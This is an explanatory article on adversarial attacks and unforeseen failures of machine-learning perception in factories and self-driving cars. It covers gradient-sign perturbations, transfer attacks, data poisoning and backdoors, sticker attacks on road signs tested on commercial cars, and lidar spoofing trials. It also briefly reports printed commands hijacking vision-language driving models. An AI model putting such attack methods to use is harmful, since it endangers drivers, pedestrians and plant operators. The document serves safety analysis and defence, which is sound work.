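# Adversarial and unforeseen errors of AI in factories and self-driving vehicles: how they arise, what they cost and how safety is argued

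## What an AI error is and how it becomes a loss

Self-driving vehicles and modern factories rely on learned models, which are programs, mostly neural networks, whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large set of adjustable numbers to example data. In a car, such a model finds pedestrians, lanes and signs in camera images. In a factory, it detects cracked parts or flags a pump with abnormal readings. These models can be very accurate on inputs that resemble their training data and badly wrong on others. An AI error is a wrong output of such a model, or a wrong action by the machine that follows from one. Such errors usually occur while the hardware is working and the software is running as its programmers wrote it.

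The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles, uses "functional safety" for hazards that come from malfunctions and "operational safety" for hazards that arise without any fault in the system, such as a missed detection, fog, glare or foreseeable misuse. Deliberate attacks have a separate literature. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, catalogues attacks on machine learning and excludes accidental flaws such as plain inaccuracy. But a collision costs the same whether an attack or the weather caused it, and both kinds of error pass through the same systems before they cause a loss.

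### One image, two machines

Suppose a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. Its camera turns light into a grid of numbers, one for each pixel and colour. A detection model takes the grid and outputs a list of objects, each with a box around it, a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence score. Other software compares the list with earlier frames and any radar or lidar (laser distance measurement) data, then predicts where each object will be a moment later. A planner picks a manoeuvre, and a controller turns it into brake pressure and steering angle. This loop repeats many times a second. The European Commission's 2022 regulation gave a time scale of seconds for choices such as when to overtake, and milliseconds for emergency braking. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) dropped those time scales but kept the split between choosing manoeuvres and controlling motion.

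*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a factory line that makes disposable gas lighters. Cameras photograph the lighters as they pass, and a neural network marks misaligned parts, surface cracks and assembly defects. On a typical line, a controller compares each part's defect score with a threshold and opens a reject gate when a part judged defective reaches it. The part keeps moving whether or not the model has finished. Chigullapally and colleagues point out that if a large vision model runs slower than the line, the line may skip the inspection and let defective products through. A defective part that passes inspection is called an escape, and a good part that is rejected is called a false reject. Moving the threshold to reduce one usually increases the other.

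In both factory machines and self-driving vehicles, a lot of software sits between the model and the motor, so it matters where one measures the error. A model-level error is a wrong output from the learned model by itself. A system-level error is a wrong action or display by the whole machine, after memory, other sensors and rules have influenced the result. Many model-level errors don't become system-level errors, for example when the model misses a pedestrian in one frame but detects them in the next.

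The software in between can also make an error persist. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested stickers on road signs with commercially sold cars and found that these cars commonly keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore fool the model every time it could detect the sign, while one who wants to make a false sign appear needs to succeed only once. In a hypothetical case where the model has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that works 90% of the time on each chance hides the sign only about 35% of the time, while a false sign with a 10% probability of being detected on each chance is registered about 65% of the time.

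### Altering an input on purpose

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. Write x for the original image as a list of numbers and d for the change:

x' = x + d, where every element of d lies between −e and +e

The bound e keeps the change small. An ordinary 8-bit image discards anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a person sees no difference when e is near that size. The bound also reflects what the attacker can do. It suits an attacker who can edit the image file and change every pixel slightly. A sticker changes a small patch by a lot, so the natural limit for that attack is the area of the patch.

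To find a good d, the attacker borrows a tool from training. Engineers train a network by means of a loss, a number that grows as the output gets further from the right answer, and its gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each adjustable weight. The same calculation works for the pixels: it gives, for each one, whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed the simplest possible use of this, which is to move every pixel by the full e in whichever direction raises the loss:

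x' = x + e · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here L is the loss, y is the correct label, ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus of each gradient component. The attack takes one step and needs no search.

Small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a model's output. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a model whose score is a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker changes each of n inputs by e, always in the direction that pushes the score the same way, the score shifts by e·m·n, where m is the average size of the weights. An image crop of 100 by 100 pixels in three colours has n = 30,000. With illustrative values of m = 0.01 and e = 0.01, the score shifts by 3, which can take a classifier from 82% sure of a pedestrian to 18%. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are all about equally large, random changes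 typically shift the score by e·m·√n, or about 0.017, which is 173 times less than the attack does.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not weighted sums, have building blocks close enough to linear for the same effect to appear. With e = 0.007, they changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph. With a much larger e of 0.25, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%. Such high confidence is worrying because a rule like "slow down when the model is unsure" would not have triggered.

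All of this also applies to data other than images. Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, used the same bound and gradient-sign step on data from a simulated chemical plant, where 52 sensor values over a stretch of time replace the pixels. They also tested random changes of ±e as a baseline for the gradient-based attacks.

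### What the attacker needs to know

An attacker needs the model's weights to compute the gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the inside of the model but may be able to send it inputs and read its answers. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, for example when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. According to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case, while black-box attacks are the most practical. Some black-box methods fool an image classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries.

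An attacker can't query a passing car a thousand times, so transfer attacks are especially important on the road. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered input on a model they have and uses it against one they cannot inspect. Wang and colleagues consider this the most realistic threat to commercial cars, whose software is closed. Pozdnyakov and colleagues set up a factory version by training a substitute network on the inputs and outputs of the plant's model, running the gradient-sign step on the substitute, and feeding the result to the original.

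Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this transfer between models to two things. Models trained for the same task learn similar functions, so changing an input in a direction that raises one model's loss tends to raise another's. The inputs that cause errors also fill broad regions rather than rare pockets. Transferred attacks were less effective than direct ones, however. When the team built altered digits on a network they had hardened against attack, an ordinary network misclassified 40.9% of them, compared with 89.4% of digits built directly against that type of network.

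An attacker can also corrupt a model's training data or labels so that the trained model errs, which is called data poisoning. The simplest method is to flip labels, for example by labelling cracked parts "good". A backdoor is harder to notice. The attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives those images a label of the attacker's choice, and the trained model behaves normally until the mark appears. NIST describes a vulnerability particular to industry. Sensor signals drift over time, so operators often retrain the intrusion detectors on control systems with data from the running plant. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining can make the detector classify them as normal, so that a real attack later goes unnoticed.

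### Search and chance

An unforeseen condition is a situation that nobody arranged and that nobody trained, designed or tested the model to handle. It might be low sun on a dirty windscreen, a lorry lying on its side, or a batch of steel with a shinier finish than the last one. These conditions arise without anyone looking for the model's weaknesses, and the model may or may not handle them correctly.

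Still, the weak spots can be the same ones. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider the set of all images that a model gets wrong. Random noise lands in that set with some probability μ, while an attacker heads for its nearest edge. For a linear model the two are tied together exactly:

distance to the nearest error = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

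where σ is the strength of the noise on each pixel value and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. An error rate of 1% in noise of strength 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. The noise itself moves a small image of 3,072 values by about 5.5. So a model that survives 99 out of 100 random disturbances has an error more than 20 times closer than those disturbances reach.

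Real networks came close to this line. In one example from Ford and colleagues, a classifier mislabelled only 0.1% of noisy copies of a photograph as a miniature poodle. The copies were at a typical distance of 31.4 from the original, but a search found an image with the same wrong label at a distance of 0.189.

This result is about noise and doesn't extend to everything that can happen on the road or in the plant, such as a lorry lying on its side. A model can also fail because it learned a cue, such as a background, that happened to go with the label in training. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) studies that case and finds that resistance to attack and resistance to changed conditions often trade off, though in some regimes attack-style changes to the data help with both. A maker who hardens a model against stickers therefore can't assume that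 it now handles new conditions better.

The probabilities of natural errors and attacks need different treatment, even when both arise from the same weakness. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) contrasts random corruption, which tests how a model does on average, with an attack, which tests the worst small change tailored to that model. One can in principle count how often low sun occurs and how often the model fails in it, and publishing the results doesn't change how often low sun occurs. For an attack, both numbers can change. The frequency depends on motive, cost and the risk of getting caught, and it can jump from zero to thousands once somebody posts a working pattern online. The chance of error depends on how well the best pattern found so far works. A million miles without incident is therefore decent evidence about how a vehicle handles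 ordinary rain, but very weak evidence about how it would handle adversarial stickers.

### Where a machine may work, and how it stops

Makers limit unforeseen conditions by restricting where the machine works. The operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds or production conditions for which a system is approved to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, uses a definition from the car industry's vocabulary standard that covers environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions. A UN body adopted global rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft requires makers to describe geographic limits, road type and condition,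 speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. A factory's operational design domain might list part numbers, lamp brightness and line speed.

Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle should operate safely inside the defined conditions, detect when they no longer hold, and then reach a safe state. A map boundary or a speed is easy to check, but "a scene unlike the training data" is much harder to detect. The lorry on its side, at noon on an approved motorway, is within all the listed limits. For cases like this, engineers add a runtime monitor, a separate check that runs while the model is in use and triggers a safe response when it detects signs of a problem.

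The safe response ends in a safe fallback, the state a machine goes to when it cannot continue safely, such as a parked car or a stopped robot. For vehicles, the European Commission calls this the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. But another driver can hit a car that has stopped in a live lane, and a stopped production line makes nothing. An oversensitive monitor causes such stoppages to prevent accidents that might never have happened. The European Commission's 2026 rules for self-parking cars make some allowance for this. A car that briefly seems to have left its domain because of a positioning error may continue once its position is confirmed, while a car that detects damage must go straight to the minimal risk condition.

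### The chain from error to loss

One product ties these pieces together:

expected loss = frequency of the input × chance of a model-level error × chance that it becomes a system-level error × chance of harm × size of the harm

Each probability assumes the step before it has happened. The numbers below are invented, round figures for a fleet of cars that encounters pedestrians with the low sun behind them.

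| Factor | Invented value | Running result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frequency of the input | 100,000 encounters a year | 100,000 encounters |
| Chance of a model-level error | 1 in 100 | 1,000 missed detections |
| Chance that it becomes a system-level error | 1 in 50 | 20 cases of late braking |
| Chance of harm | 1 in 10 | 2 collisions |
| Size of the harm | $1 million each | $2 million a year |

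Halving any factor halves the loss, so improving the model is not always the best use of money. A narrower operational design domain cuts the frequency. A second sensor cuts the share of missed detections that lead to late braking. A lower speed cuts both the chance of a collision and its severity.

Suppose an attacker alters one spot on the road, 1,000 cars pass before anyone notices, and the model errs in 90% of them. If the other factors stay the same, that spot costs $1.8 million, nearly as much as a year of low sun. The other factors will probably change, though, because a competent attacker picks a spot where the second sensor doesn't help. Cars that run the same software also tend to fail on the same input, so the losses come in clusters, which an average doesn't show.

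The size of the harm depends on different losses on the road and in a factory. On the road, these are injury, death and property damage, followed by investigations, lawsuits, lost permits and software recalls. In a software recall, a maker files a formal safety defect report with the regulator and fixes the defect with a software update. A recall can happen without a crash. Factory errors can also injure people, through a robot for instance, but more of the harm is scrap, rework, stopped lines, damaged equipment and claims from customers who received escapes. The chance of harm from a false reject is close to one, and the size of that harm is about the price of a part, so a factory can lose significant money without an accident.

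## Altered road signs and what they do to cars on sale

An attacker at the roadside can change only the objects in front of a car's camera, not the image inside it. Road signs are a tempting target because they are unguarded and a printed sticker can alter them. Researchers have put patterned stickers on stop signs and speed limit signs since 2017, and their early results looked alarming. But in tests on cars on sale, attempts to hide a real sign mostly failed, while a newer attack that makes a false sign appear worked nearly every time on the two cars its designers tried.

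### How a printed patch survives distance, angle and light

A pattern computed for a single photograph usually stops working once somebody prints it and a camera sees it from somewhere else. As a car approaches, the sign grows from a few pixels to a large shape, the angle shifts, and the light is whatever the day provides. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the standard remedy, called Expectation Over Transformation, in which the attacker optimises the pattern for the average of many simulated views. For a patch, the goal is:

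best patch = the p that maximises E[ P(y | A(x, t, p)) ]

Here p is the patch, x is a street photograph, and t is a random transformation such as a change of size, angle or brightness. A(x, t, p) is the photograph with the transformed patch pasted in, P is the probability that the model outputs y, the result the attacker wants, and E is the average over photographs and transformations.

To find such a patch, a program pastes a first attempt into a photograph, uses the model's gradient to adjust the patch so that y becomes more likely, and repeats this with a new photograph and transformation. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, added blur to the transformations to imitate a shaking camera, and reduced resolution to imitate a distant sign. They tested their patches on more than 1,000 video clips, shot from up to 30 metres away and up to 60 degrees to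 either side, in sun, under cloud and at night.

The best-known early attack comes from *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), which used a method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). The researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and got a model to read it as a different sign of their choice in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames they shot from a moving car. They had trained the model themselves on a library of sign images. They cautioned that the attack would most likely not work unchanged on existing self-driving cars, as Morris (2017) reported in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*.

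One reason for caution was that the model was a classifier, which receives a picture already cropped to the sign and only has to name it. A car needs a detector, which must first find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested altered stop signs from the same line of research on two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and the signs fooled neither. But within a year, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reported stickers that made a version of YOLO miss a stop sign in 85.0% of indoor frames and 63.5% of outdoor ones.

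Patterns of this kind still work on research models. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested two printed bars, covering about 19% of a 35 mph sign, on four standard image classifiers. The classifiers misread the sign in 10 of 16 photographs, all taken from less than five metres away, and in 4 of 16 with a defence the paper proposes.

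### Hiding a sign and faking one

A hiding attack makes a car miss a real sign, and an appearing attack makes it register a sign that isn't there. A car that misses a stop sign can enter a junction without slowing. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* that a false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make a car brake suddenly with traffic behind it. They add that showing a false sign is easier than hiding a real one. Hiding a sign means tampering with that particular sign, whereas the pattern for a false one can go on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt.

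Considering the model alone, a false sign is harder to pull off than a patch that hides a real one. Jia and colleagues explain that a hiding patch only has to destroy the features by which a model recognises a sign, while a false sign has to imitate them. The imitation must also work on a model the attacker has never seen. In their transfer tests, false signs built on one version of YOLO almost completely failed on two other detectors.

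Most of these studies score an attack by counting frames. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), for example, uses the share of video frames in which the attack fools the detector. This gives every frame equal weight, although a patch has much more effect from nearby than from far away.

*Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such patches with a small test car and a stop sign. Without a patch, the detector's confidence in the sign was 0.78 at a distance of 30 centimetres. Large optimised patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36 at that distance, but by at most 0.013 at 90 centimetres.

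Plain squares were surprisingly effective in the same experiment. A large white square lowered the detector's confidence by 0.27 at 30 centimetres, and at 60 centimetres a large black square had a larger effect than any of the optimised patches. Part of the optimised patches' effect may therefore come just from covering some of the sign. A study that doesn't test plain squares for comparison can't show how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern.

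### Four cars on a car-park roof

Before 2024, there was little evidence from cars on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign reader. Jia and colleagues drove an unnamed 2021 model past altered signs with a limit of 40, and the car failed to display the limit. Neither result provides much evidence about other makes.

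Wang and colleagues, who presented their work at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose the four from a list of the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but under an agreement with the manufacturers they identify them only as C1 to C4. C1 reads stop signs, C3 and C4 read speed limit signs, and C2 reads both, which makes five functions to attack.

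The team chose three published hiding attacks that had already worked on unseen models in the physical world: the detector version of RP2, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* (SIB) and the one from Jia's team (FTE). They built each attack on two models of their own, a version of YOLO and a version of Faster R-CNN, and used stop signs and 25 mph signs. Five functions, three attacks and two models made 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times.

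The cars started about 50 metres from the sign and drove towards it at about 5 mph, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, meaning before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. With unaltered signs, every car displayed the right sign in every run.

| Attack | Average transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the four cars |
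| --- | --- | --- |
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Two of the 30 combinations worked: RP2 built on Faster R-CNN and SIB built on YOLO. Both succeeded against C2's stop-sign function in all three runs. The other 28 failed every time, including all those against C2's reading of speed limits. FTE had the best published record and had worked against the 2021 car, but it failed in all of these tests.

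### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

The sign memory described earlier may partly explain why these results differ from the published ones. To test for it, Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited 20 to 60 seconds and drove past the spot. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as though the sign were still there, even after a minute, but C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for at most three seconds, so this memory is a separate design feature, which the team calls spatial memorization. It makes sense for a car to remember signs, since a stop sign still applies after a lorry has blocked the view of it.

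Because the car remembers signs, the share of frames in which a patch works doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. Suppose a patch never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half, so that it works in 50% of frames. If the patch is meant to hide a sign, the attack always fails, because the car detects the sign in the far half, remembers it and displays it. If the patch is meant to fake a sign, the attack always succeeds, because the car detects the fake in the near half and remembers it.

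The general version needs the distance d over which the car can read the sign, its speed v, and the shortest time t in which it can commit a sign to memory. The approach then contains about m = d/(v·t) detection moments. If the attack works at moment i with probability pᵢ, and the moments are independent:

chance of hiding a real sign = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

chance of registering a false sign = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₘ)

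These formulas give the 35% and 65% in the earlier example of ten chances, where the hiding patch worked 90% of the time at each chance and the false sign worked 10% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. The patch, the model and the light stay the same throughout, so a patch that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If the moments were perfectly correlated, the two chances would be 90% and 10%, as the frame counts suggest. Uneven success, however, lowers the chance of hiding the sign. A patch that always works at nine moments and never at the tenth averages 90% but fails to hide the sign from a car with memory. The results from D'Urso's team suggest that the weak moments come early, while the sign is still far off. The usual way of making patches doesn't help, because it maximises average success over many views, while hiding a sign from a car with memory depends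 on the worst view.

When Wang and colleagues rescored older attacks with these formulas, the success rate of white-box attacks fell from about 56% to about 7%. Hiding attacks transferred to an unseen model succeeded about 13% of the time. Some design improvements that had seemed to add more than 20 percentage points added about one. Hiding could also change from the easier of the two kinds of attack, when measured by frame count, to the harder one once memory was taken into account.

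Memory can't fully explain the roof results, though. C1 resisted every attack despite being the only car without memory, and C2, the car that failed, has memory. C1's model seems to have been a poor match for patches built on YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

This makes C2's failures look worse. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres. If the car can memorise a sign in one second, and each second is independent of the others, a patch would need about a 97% chance of working in each second to have an even chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach. Two different patches hid it for the whole approach three times out of three.

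### How far 2 in 30 reassures

The 6.67% figure is an average over patches, but an attacker has no reason to choose a patch at random. Someone who tried all six stop-sign patches would have fooled C2, one of the two cars that read stop signs, even though the other cars did well.

The sample is also small. An attack with a true success rate of 63% would still fail three times in a row about once in twenty tries, so three failures are weak evidence about any one combination. But every combination either always worked or never did, which suggests that the results are repeatable. We would probably learn more from testing more cars than from doing more runs.

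Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because they count the total sales of all five candidate brands, including one they didn't test, and assume that different models of a brand share a sign reader. The cars are anonymous, so outsiders can't check whether C2 is a rare model or a bestseller. The team reported the weakness to C2's manufacturer.

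The attacks were probably weaker than a determined attacker's would be. None of the three original teams had released its code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and conversations with their authors, and the rebuilt versions didn't always perform like the originals. Nobody tuned the patches to these cars either, but an attacker who bought or rented a C3 could keep trying new patches on it until one worked.

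The low speed matters too, in a way that follows from the formulas. A faster car has fewer moments in which to detect a sign. If it can read signs from 50 metres and needs one second to memorise them, the chances change like this:

| | 5 mph (about 22 moments) | 35 mph (about 3 moments) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiding patch that works 90% of the time at each moment | 10% | 73% |
| False sign that works 10% of the time at each moment | 90% | 27% |

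These numbers are rough. One second was the shortest display the team tried, so the real memory time may be shorter. Motion blur at 35 mph could also weaken a patch. Still, a slow drive across a car park is close to the hardest case for a hiding attack, so the results there may understate what the same stickers would do on an ordinary street.

However, these tests measured only what symbol the dashboard showed. An attentive driver can still see the sign with the stickers on it, so a missing stop symbol does no harm by itself. The university's press release, UC Irvine (2025), emphasised how cheap and easy the attacks are and referred to "potentially dangerous driving behavior". Stickers are cheap, but the experiment didn't measure driving behaviour, and 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. Tests like these also don't help to estimate how often anyone would put such stickers on a public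 road, which is the first factor in the expected loss.

### False signs in newer tests

If the memory formulas are right, attacks that make a car detect a false sign should work much better on commercial cars than attacks that hide a real one. Ma and colleagues tested false-sign attacks on two production cars. They steered a text-to-image generator towards patterns that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but a person takes for graffiti or a logo. Of the 121 people they asked, 21% thought such an image contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine sign.

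They drove each car ten times past each set-up, with the printed pattern either straight ahead or off to the side, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs they moved the car away from the site to clear its memory. In 97% of the runs, the cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign that did not exist.

That is very different from 2 in 30, but memory isn't the only possible cause, because the cars and the attack were also different. In digital tests on eight detectors, the new patterns produced a false stop sign 82.7% of the time on average, against 17.0% for the older SIB pattern, so they were already much better at fooling unfamiliar models. The test covered two cars and two kinds of sign. Two members of the team had also worked on the car-park study, so the test isn't an independent check of that work. A fair comparison would test hiding and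 appearing attacks of the same generation on the same cars.

A false symbol on a car's display also doesn't mean the car will stop. Ma and colleagues tested braking in a driving simulator, where the car stopped for their pattern in all ten runs and never stopped for any of the three older patterns they compared it with. They attribute this to the distance at which the patterns are detected. In their outdoor recordings, a detector recognised the SIB pattern only from about 15 metres, and theirs from as far as 30. One late detection may be enough to display a symbol, but a car needs time and distance to act on a sign.

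Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, found the same limit with pedestrians. They hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a red camellia. When they put the flower on a signpost in a simulator, the car stopped as it would for a real sign. When they put it on one pedestrian's T-shirt, the picture still pushed the model towards seeing a stop sign, but the car never stopped in ten runs because the shirt was too small. They then split the flower between two pedestrians standing so that the halves lined up from the camera's position, but this also failed. The car stopped, in up to half of the runs, only when the two pedestrians walked at about the car's speed, which kept the pattern in view for longer.

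Hiding attacks also have less effect on a complete driving system than on the detector alone. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on the complete system, which also includes tracking, planning and control.

Driving systems that can read text may be vulnerable to a simpler attack that uses printed commands. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* (2026) reports that such commands worked in 81.8% of driving-simulator tests on models that handle both images and language. In a hallway, a small robotic vehicle followed a sign reading "Proceed Onward" even though its model had identified a possible collision.

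## False signals to lidar, sensor fusion and learned driving models

A sticker changes the colours of a sign but not its shape, so it has almost no effect on lidar, which measures shape and distance. Robotaxis usually carry both cameras and lidar because each makes up for the other's weaknesses. But lidar can also receive false signals, and some objects can cause errors in both sensors at once. Newer driving models also combine perception and planning in a single network, which leaves fewer places to catch an error.

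### How a false pulse becomes a false distance

A lidar fires a short pulse of infrared laser light and times its reflection:

distance = c · t / 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond, and t is the time between firing and return. Dividing by two accounts for the trip out and back. A wall 30 metres away returns the pulse after 200 nanoseconds. The lidar repeats this in many directions, up to millions of times a second, and the measured positions form a point cloud. A detection model then searches the cloud for cars and people.

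The receiver can't easily distinguish its own pulse from another laser's. If a stronger pulse from a laser at the roadside arrives after 100 nanoseconds, the lidar puts a point at 15 metres instead of 30. Researchers call this lidar spoofing. An attacker who controls the timing precisely can create a false object, such as a car or a wall. Hiding a real object takes less precision, because the attacker only has to scatter its points to random distances until the detector no longer recognises a shape. For road signs, hiding was the harder attack because of the cars' memory.

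### Nine lidars compared

Earlier researchers had tested spoofing almost entirely on one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars, six of them from a newer generation, in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024. On the VLP-16, they could place more than 6,000 false points in a shape of their choice. A car close ahead produces only about 2,000, so an attacker can fake a car without exploiting any weakness in the detection model. None of the other lidars they measured allowed that much control.

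Two features of newer lidars make false points harder to inject. Some lidars use timing randomisation, which means they fire at slightly irregular intervals so that an attacker can't predict the next pulse. The false points then appear at the wrong distances, off by as much as 45 metres on the Livox Horizon. The Hesai XT32 instead uses pulse fingerprinting. It appears to send pulses in pairs with a changing gap and accept only reflections with the same gap. Makers introduced both features to stop nearby lidars from interfering with each other, and the security benefit is a side effect.

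Whether scattered points still look like a car depends on the detection model. The team applied the measured scatter to recorded road data and tested versions of one network design trained on different data. The ghost car fooled the version from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, 10% of the time on average. It fooled the version trained on nuScenes, a public collection of street recordings, every time. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points. That helps it find real cars that are mostly out of view and makes it harder to blind, but it also lets a few stray points pass for a car.

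Timing randomisation gave less protection against attacks that hide real objects. In a physical test, the attack made five real cars disappear from Apollo's detector for more than ten seconds. Sato and colleagues then simulated an Apollo car driving at 40 km/h towards a stationary one. The car crashed in all ten runs with both the VLP-16 and the Robosense Helios, which has timing randomisation, if the attack began at least 18 metres from the stationary car. A car at that speed covers 18 metres in about 1.6 seconds, so even a short attack was enough to cause a crash.

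With the XT32, the simulated car never crashed. The attack still hid the target car from Apollo's detector in 32% of tests on the model alone, but this wasn't enough to make the complete system lose track of it.

### At 60 km/h on a private road

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues' 2025 paper, *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, describes a removal attack that uses rough knowledge of when the lidar scans the target. The attack hid a real car 12 metres from a stationary XT32 in 98% of measurements over 15 seconds. The older attack had removed at most about 20% of the points on this lidar.

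They also tested moving vehicles. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road, at 10 to 60 km/h, towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. The attack equipment stood at the roadside and could aim at the lidar from 110 metres away. Detection software processed the lidar data but didn't control the car. They used the older attack on the Livox Horizon, which has timing randomisation, and the newer one on the Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting. The attack figures below are for 60 km/h.

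| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon: detected without attack | Horizon: attack success | AT128: detected without attack | AT128: attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

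In the Horizon results, the detector always found the pedestrian between 20 and 40 metres without an attack and almost never did under attack. Higher speeds didn't make the attack less effective. Braking from 60 km/h takes about 20 metres, plus the distance the car covers before the brakes act, so a car at that speed that first detects someone in its path at 20 metres will probably hit them.

The AT128 results are harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 metres, the detector found the pedestrian only 49% of the time without an attack, so a 50% attack success rate at that range is little evidence that the attack worked. The comparison is reliable only beyond 50 metres. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at close range to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's signal, and they expect better equipment to fix it.

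In a separate test, the researchers let self-driving software control a small development vehicle with a Velodyne VLP-32c, a first-generation lidar. The vehicle stopped seven metres short of an inflatable mock car when there was no attack, but drove into it at 5 km/h when attacked. When the researchers faked a wall instead, the vehicle, travelling at 15 km/h, stopped and didn't move for the rest of the attack. Training a better model wouldn't have helped, because the software found objects by grouping nearby lidar points rather than with a neural network.

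These tests show that the attack can work at road speeds and can cause a crash, but no single test showed both. The self-driving runs were slow because the team's test site was limited, and the road was straight and flat. The equipment was also expensive. Neither study included the lidars that Waymo builds for its robotaxis, which may have other protections. Before publishing, the team warned companies that use lidar in highly automated vehicles.

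Stronger fingerprints would help, but eye safety limits the laser's total power. Splitting each measurement into N pulses gives each pulse 1/N of the power and cuts the range to roughly 1/√N of its original value, so four pulses would halve it. A simpler option is to detect the attack and slow down. Sato and colleagues think detection should be fairly easy, because a hiding attack fills part of the point cloud with distinctive noise. Their follow-up, Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), *From Lab to Road*, covers both attack and detection.

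But detecting the noise doesn't reveal the scene behind it. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) points out that false and genuine points look the same once the lidar has converted its signal into distances. The paper proposes recovering the scene from the full record of the light that reached the receiver. Attacks don't have to use light. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated electromagnetic interference as a way to manipulate lidar output.

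### What a second sensor adds

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one picture of the surroundings. Cameras capture colour and texture but don't measure distance directly, while lidar measures distance but doesn't capture colour or texture. Some systems run a separate model on each sensor and merge the results with hand-written rules. Others use a neural network to combine the data, sometimes at an earlier stage.

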